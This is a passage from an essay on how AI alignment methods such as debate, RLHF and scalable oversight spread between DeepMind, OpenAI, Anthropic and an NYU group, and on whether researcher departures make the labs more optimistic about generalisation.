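Amodei and Askell, who knew debate, were at Anthropic from the start. Yet much of the lab's experimental work on it came through Bowman's group at New York University. Employing people who know a method is evidently not enough, because somebody has to want to spend years on it. That person can be outside the labs and learn of the method from a published paper.

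In his 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman credited Tamera Lanham, a colleague at Anthropic, with helping to write up the agenda "into a coherent thing".

Bowman also brought QuALITY, a reading test built by his university group and used in the sandwiching and debate experiments. DeepMind used it too in 2024, but because the test had been published, its researchers only had to download it.

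### Why so much appeared in 2022

The most important moves for the early work happened around 2019 and 2021, but much of the resulting research came out in 2022. That year DeepMind published GopherCite and Sparrow, OpenAI published its critic for summaries, Anthropic published sandwiching and constitutional AI, and the New York group published its first debate experiments. If publication timing depended only on when people arrived, Irving's work at DeepMind should have appeared well before Leike's at OpenAI.

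Better language models are the most likely reason for the timing, since knowing how debate was supposed to work did not help much until models could argue. Irving recalled that OpenAI tried to use RLHF on language in 2017 and failed. In July 2022, about three years after he moved to DeepMind, he told Filan, "I still haven't implemented the full system". His team had built only parts of it, and he expected debates over many rounds to take "a little while more". Bowman said his group used human debaters at first because language models were not yet reliable enough to be interesting.

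The more general ideas also have more than one origin. Christiano told TIME that RLHF was "a very early and natural step", and that others had already studied how to learn values from people in simpler settings. He pointed out in the discussion under Vika's post that AlphaGo Zero and Expert Iteration came out around the same time as his work. Counting Leike's proposal, several groups arrived at similar loops within about two years.

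Debate has no comparable second origin in this history. The versions at DeepMind and Anthropic both go back to the 2018 paper. Without Irving, the labs would probably still have trained models to criticise other models, as OpenAI did under Leike. They would have been less likely to arrive at a zero-sum game backed by a proof about complexity classes. But the lack of a second origin makes the case for Irving's importance look somewhat stronger than it is, because other researchers had no need to reinvent debate once his paper was public.

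### Do the doubters leave?

If the "evaporative cooling" that Irving mentioned to Reed is happening, departures also change what a lab's staff believe. A liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape, and in the same way, if doubters leave the labs more often than others, those who stay will be more optimistic on average, even if nobody changes their mind.

A small difference in departure rates can add up. Suppose a lab has 50 researchers who trust generalisation and 50 who don't, and hires nobody. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second leave each year, about 30 who trust it and 16 who don't remain after five years. The share who trust it rises from 50% to 64%. Such a lab might lose interest in debate simply because fewer of its staff think they need it.

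At least one recent departure resembles what Irving described. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in alarm after three years. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger had written *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) for colleagues at Anthropic and later adapted it for the public. He considered current models fairly well aligned but was still "very worried" about future ones. Leike, who once warned researchers to try hard to avoid relying on generalisation, moved from one lab to another, where he co-leads a team.

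People who left have mostly given other reasons. Christiano wanted to do theory. Saunders said he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI", as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. Irving told TIME that labs cannot easily put safety ahead of economic pressure even if they want to. These reasons don't directly support his suggestion, but they don't rule it out either, since somebody who expects good behaviour to generalise has less cause to worry about a lab's priorities.

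The idea that people carried these approaches between labs fits DeepMind less well. Irving, who distrusted generalisation, left, but in its next major plan the lab still placed more hope in debate than in understanding and controlling how models generalise. Amodei's career doesn't fit neatly either. Irving recalls him as the optimist in their disagreement at OpenAI, yet Amodei left that lab too, although he went on to run another.

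Optimism could also grow among the people who stay. Irving told Reed that researchers at the labs have repeatedly seen experiments succeed, and that they are more encouraged than he is by how current models behave. In *Reflections on AISI* he gave other reasons why the labs' safety strategies are so alike: some research is easiest to do inside a company, the labs have similar cultural preferences, and there is "a dose of groupthink". He included himself, saying he had underrated independent research while he worked at a lab. A survey that asked researchers about generalisation when they joined a lab and again some years later, whether or not they had left, could show how much of the optimism comes from people leaving and how much from people changing their minds.
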